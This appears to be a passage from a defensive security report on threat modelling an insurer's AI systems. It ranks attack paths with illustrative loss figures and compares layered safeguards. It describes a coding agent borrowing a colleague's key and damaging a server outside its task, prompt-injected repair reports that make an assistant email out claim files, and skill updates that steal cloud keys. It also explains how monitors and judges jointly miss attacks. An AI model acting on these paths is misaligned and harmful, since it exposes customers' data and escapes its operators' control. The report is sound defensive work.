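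The insurer also has to decide whether the gateway should store prompts. MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop saw a conflict between keeping prompts and tool records for investigations and protecting the sensitive information in them. Deleting everything after a month would limit how much a thief could take, but companies sometimes learn of a breach nearly three months later, when the records they need would be gone. The insurer could keep tool calls and rule verdicts for a year, mask bank and medical details in the prompts, and send the masked prompts to a separate store that the gateway can write to but not read.

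Buying everything from one supplier can weaken the separation between the AI gateway, the keys and the logs. Since acquiring Protect AI, Palo Alto Networks has also acquired Portkey, which makes an AI gateway, and CyberArk, which manages credentials. A single platform is easier to run, and its tools may share evidence more quickly. But if one administrator account controls all three, an attacker who steals it can read the prompts, use the keys and erase the record of both.

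## Building a threat model for a whole portfolio

The insurer now has more controls to choose from than it can afford, and a separate threat model for each system won't settle which to buy first. A threat model for the whole portfolio compares paths to harm across systems and takes account of what the systems share. The work has seven steps:

1. List the systems.
2. Draw where data goes and what each credential allows.
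3. Mark the places where trust changes.
4. Write out the paths by which harm could happen.
5. Estimate how likely and how costly each path is.
6. Choose controls.
7. Decide which events will force a review.

### Systems, flows and boundaries

To decide which systems in the inventory need the most attention, Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* suggests asking whether each one can call tools, whether it keeps anything between sessions, and what it can write to. Mend.io sells inventory tools, but asking these questions doesn't require buying one. The coding agent comes first by these criteria because almost everything the insurer runs depends on the code the agent changes. The claims classifier calls no tools, but it still writes a label that can release a payment.

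The drawing needs one set of arrows for data and another for permissions. The permission arrows should show everything a credential allows, which may be much more than its purpose requires. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives the example of an extension that reads the current user's documents but connects through an account with access to everyone's. If the insurer's assistant works this way, its permission arrow should go to the whole claims database, and the team will have found a serious problem before considering any particular attacker.

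The team then marks each system's trust boundaries on the same drawing. An update from outside crosses the boundary again, so the team needs to mark the coding agent's skills at each new version as well as at installation.

### Catalogues of known attacks

A team that lists attack paths from memory will mostly list attacks it has read about. Public catalogues can supply some of the ones it misses.

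OWASP (2026) released the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August. OWASP (2025) had released a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications the previous December, with entries on hijacked behaviour, misuse of tools and abuse of identities. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the LLM list covers a model used as a component of an application, and the agent list applies when the model acts, with its own tools and memory. The classifier falls under the LLM list and the coding agent mostly under the agent list, while the assistant needs both.

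These lists are short enough to work through in an afternoon. Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools, recommends naming the feature that makes each listed risk possible. If no feature does, either the risk is irrelevant or the team has overlooked a system. The team should also note the edition, because the code LLM06 meant excessive agency in 2025 and means unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing) in 2026.

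MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Like ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary intrusion techniques, ATLAS groups techniques by the attacker's aim at each stage, from reconnaissance to the final damage. This makes it useful for finding a missing step in an attack path, such as how an attacker gets from a hostile document to a working key. The insurer would need ATT&CK too, since an attacker who has the key can continue the attack without touching any AI system.

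Cisco's taxonomy is the most detailed. Chang and colleagues list 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 variants, with separate lists of 22 supply-chain threats and 14 threats to the Model Context Protocol. In one example, an attacker registers a tool under the same name as a genuine database tool but with a higher priority, so agents connect to the attacker's version. The insurer could easily miss this attack because its programmers would have approved the genuine tool.

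Chang and colleagues also rated the catalogues on seven criteria. They gave Cisco's taxonomy full marks on all seven. OWASP got partial marks on the supply chain and on multiple agents and tools, while ATLAS got partial marks on the first and none on the second. However, Cisco was rating its own work, and the ratings predate OWASP's 2026 edition. The insurer could start with OWASP's lists, use ATLAS to complete each path, and use Cisco's taxonomy when it writes tests.

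### Six paths on one scale

A useful path is specific enough to test. For example, an update to an installed skill makes the coding agent send a programmer's cloud keys to an outside address, as in the skills.sh campaign, and the attacker uses the keys to enter the insurer's cloud account. A control could interrupt the attack at each of those steps.

The table gives a supply-chain path and a runtime path for each system. The last column is the yearly chance multiplied by the loss. **All the figures are illustrative** and assume only ordinary security measures.

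| Path | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, supply chain: a skill update steals cloud keys | 10% | £3,000,000 | £300,000 |
| Assistant, supply chain: a malicious package steals cloud keys from the build server | 5% | £3,000,000 | £150,000 |
| Assistant, runtime: a repair report makes it email out strangers' claim files | 20% | £500,000 | £100,000 |
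| Coding agent, runtime: it borrows a colleague's key and damages a server outside its task | 20% | £200,000 | £40,000 |
| Classifier, supply chain: a stranger takes over the base model's name and uploads a file that runs code | 1% | £2,000,000 | £20,000 |
| Classifier, runtime: a fraud ring learns which wording gets claims marked "routine" | 30% | £50,000 | £15,000 |

The coding agent's runtime path has no attacker. A team that works only from catalogues of attacks could leave it out.

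A frequent minor incident and a rare catastrophe can also have the same expected loss. The insurer may therefore want a separate rule that any path with a loss above, say, £2.5 million gets a control, however unlikely it seems.

### How OWASP ranked the risks

OWASP's ranking offers some outside evidence on which paths matter. Earlier editions relied on a vote by practitioners. For 2026, according to the software security company ReversingLabs, the project also gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, of which 6,639 had enough detail for its classifiers to sort. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The project's leaders wanted the incident data to move an entry when it differed greatly from the vote, without letting one noisy year overturn the judgement of hundreds of people.

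Prompt injection and disclosure of sensitive information kept the top two places. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third because voters judged that agents with real permissions were causing damage, and the incident record supported this. Supply chain fell from third to fourth because excessive agency moved past it. The drop doesn't show that supply chains are safer, and the package worms of 2026 suggest the opposite. OWASP ranks data and model poisoning separately, in fifth place, though the insurer would count much of it as supply-chain risk.

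The two entries also describe different parts of an attack, with "supply chain" covering how an attacker gets in and "excessive agency" covering how much the compromised or mistaken system can then do. The skill that steals cloud keys belongs under both. Their ranking, third and fourth, is no reason for the insurer to finish with permissions before it looks at packages.

Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disagrees with the emphasis on limiting agents. He told ReversingLabs that "the cure for excessive agency is more agency", because an agent with less freedom is also less able to find and fix its own faults. He would invest in fast feedback instead of more approval steps. This is reasonable for a coding agent's mistakes in a test environment, where the insurer can undo them. But the insurer can't use feedback to recall an email containing a stranger's medical details, so it needs to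 limit that action in advance.

### Guesses and missing incidents

The probabilities in the table are guesses, because nobody has counted the insurers that use coding agents and worked out how many lost keys to a skill. Attackers also react to what the insurer does, so even a well-measured rate could change once a new control makes another path the easier one.

Incident records are a poor remedy because they are a biased sample. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made OWASP's top ten by raw incident count. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if real attacks were rare or if victims hadn't noticed them. By contrast, voters put misinformation, meaning wrong output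 that people or software act on, near the bottom, though it ranked near the top in the incident record, perhaps partly because a wrong answer leaves visible results.

Votes have biases too, since practitioners may worry most about the attacks they work on. Research also has gaps. Chu found that only 6.3% of the classifications in a survey of agent security concerned slow or dormant attacks on groups of agents, their suppliers and their governance, although these include some of the most severe threats. The insurer can reasonably raise an estimate when it reads of an incident, but it should be slow to lower one just because it has read of none.

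Readers can test OWASP's ranking by changing the weights given to the vote and the incidents. Disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency would still rank high based on either one alone. Prompt injection ranks first only because the vote has so much weight, and misinformation would rank higher if the incidents had more.

### Which rankings survive

The insurer can test its table in a similar way. Suppose each expected loss could be up to *k* times too high or too low. Path A is then certain to stay above path B only if A's estimate is more than *k*² times B's, because A could be overestimated while B is underestimated.

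If each estimate could be off by up to a factor of three, a pair of paths is certain to keep its order only when the ratio between their estimates exceeds nine. Only three of the 15 pairs in the table meet that condition. The skill path stays above both classifier paths, and the package path stays above the fraud ring's path. With errors of up to a factor of five, no pair is certain to keep its order.

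That is a little too pessimistic, because some errors affect several paths at once. The skill and package paths both end with stolen cloud keys. If the £3 million cost estimate for that theft is wrong, it is wrong for both paths, so their order depends only on which theft is more likely.

The ranking of controls is much less sensitive to errors in the estimates than the ranking of paths. Narrower credentials would reduce the damage on every path except the fraud ring's. Cutting the loss on those five paths by 80% would save £488,000 a year, while an injection filter that stopped 90% of hostile repair reports would save £90,000. The filter would save more only if the loss estimates for the other four paths were about 40 times too high, or if narrower credentials cut losses by less than 15%. The comparison leaves out what each control costs to run. Still, the insurer should start with credentials,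 whether a skill or a package is the greater danger.

### What a second layer adds

After narrowing the credentials, the insurer may still want two controls on the assistant's runtime path. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that security advice often recommends layers without indicating how much each one helps. Suppose a filter misses 10% of attacks and a policy check misses 20%. Out of 1,000 hostile reports, 100 get past the filter. If the two controls fail independently, the policy check misses 20 of those 100, for a joint miss rate of 2%. But if all 100 are among the 200 that the policy check would miss, all 100 succeed, so the joint miss rate is 10% and the policy check adds nothing to the filter.

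Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the cases in between. If the controls have miss rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their failures on the same inputs, then:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For the insurer this comes to 0.02 + 0.12ρ. A moderate correlation of 0.3 gives 5.6%, nearly three times the figure for independent controls. The highest possible correlation here is two-thirds, which gives the 10% limit. Below that, the second control still stops some attacks that the first missed.

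Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards miss the same actions, using 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. A set of 174 fixed text rules missed 13.4% of the 560, and a language model acting as judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% missed 5.2% together, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent.

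Mend.io argues that a model shouldn't check output from its own model family, since the two will share blind spots. Yang's results suggest that using a judge from another vendor may not help much, because pairs of judges from different companies overlapped about as much as pairs from the same company. Pairing a judge with a fixed rule seems better than adding a second judge.

But the rules performed poorly outside the area they were written for, missing 52.9% of the actions they should have stopped in a separate set of cases about cloud systems and software delivery. Adding rules for cloud systems cut their overall miss rate by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a panel of three judges had let through. A control's score on its own is therefore a poor guide to what it will add to existing ones.

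Yang's study tested a fixed collection of actions and could not establish that the rules and judges fail independently. An attacker who studies both controls will look for reports that both miss, so the insurer shouldn't treat 2% as a forecast. It can measure the joint miss rate directly by running the same hostile reports through both controls and counting those that pass both. At a 2% rate, 50 reports would produce about one failure, so the test needs several hundred, including some from testers who are allowed to adapt their attacks.

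The team also has to decide what counts as a miss. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of harmful actions when a request for human review counted as a catch, and 9.8% when it didn't. The higher figure applies if nobody at the insurer reviews requests overnight and the software lets actions proceed without an answer.

This arithmetic works only if both controls can detect the attack. Chu argues that a control in one part of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another. If the insurer's filter reads repair reports but not the assistant's saved notes, it misses every attack that starts from a note. The joint miss rate for those attacks is then the policy check's 20%.

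### Failures that systems share

The same problem arises between systems. Suppose each of the insurer's three systems has a 5% chance of a serious compromise in a given year. If these risks are independent, the chance that all three systems are compromised in the same year is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. Now suppose that all three depend on one gateway, and that 2 of each system's 5 percentage points come from an attacker taking over that gateway. The chance that all three are compromised together is now at least 2%, which is 160 times higher. Three separate threat models would miss this increase because each would still show a 5% risk.

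Shared credentials connect attack paths that seemed separate. If the cloud keys on programmers' machines also give access to the claims database, an attacker who compromises the coding agent through a skill can steal customer records. The team that runs the customer assistant may have secured its own software well but never examined the coding agent's skills.

Sharing a model links systems more loosely. If the assistant and the coding agent use the same hosted model, malicious text that works on one is more likely to work on the other, though their different instructions and tools may still prevent harm. A faulty new version of the model would reach both at once.

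The insurer should therefore give each shared component its own row in the table, with the combined loss from everything that depends on it. A gateway with a 2% yearly chance of compromise and a £6 million combined loss would have an expected yearly loss of £120,000 and rank third. Separate keys for each system would reduce that loss even if the chance of compromise stayed the same.

### Events that force a review

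A yearly review is too slow for systems that change every week. The insurer should reopen the affected part of the threat model when:

- a system gains a tool, a credential or a new source of outside text;
- a model, skill or other supplied component changes version;
- two systems begin to share something;
- a supplier reports an incident, or a control stops a real attack;
- OWASP or another catalogue adds an attack that the team hadn't considered.

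Most of these events appear in a purchase order or a code change, so the insurer can attach the review to approvals it already requires. A change of model version may appear in neither. In Yang's study, an earlier version of one judge answered 50 of 112 batches of requests. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of this was a field in each reply that named the model. The insurer's software should record that field and alert the system's owner when it changes.
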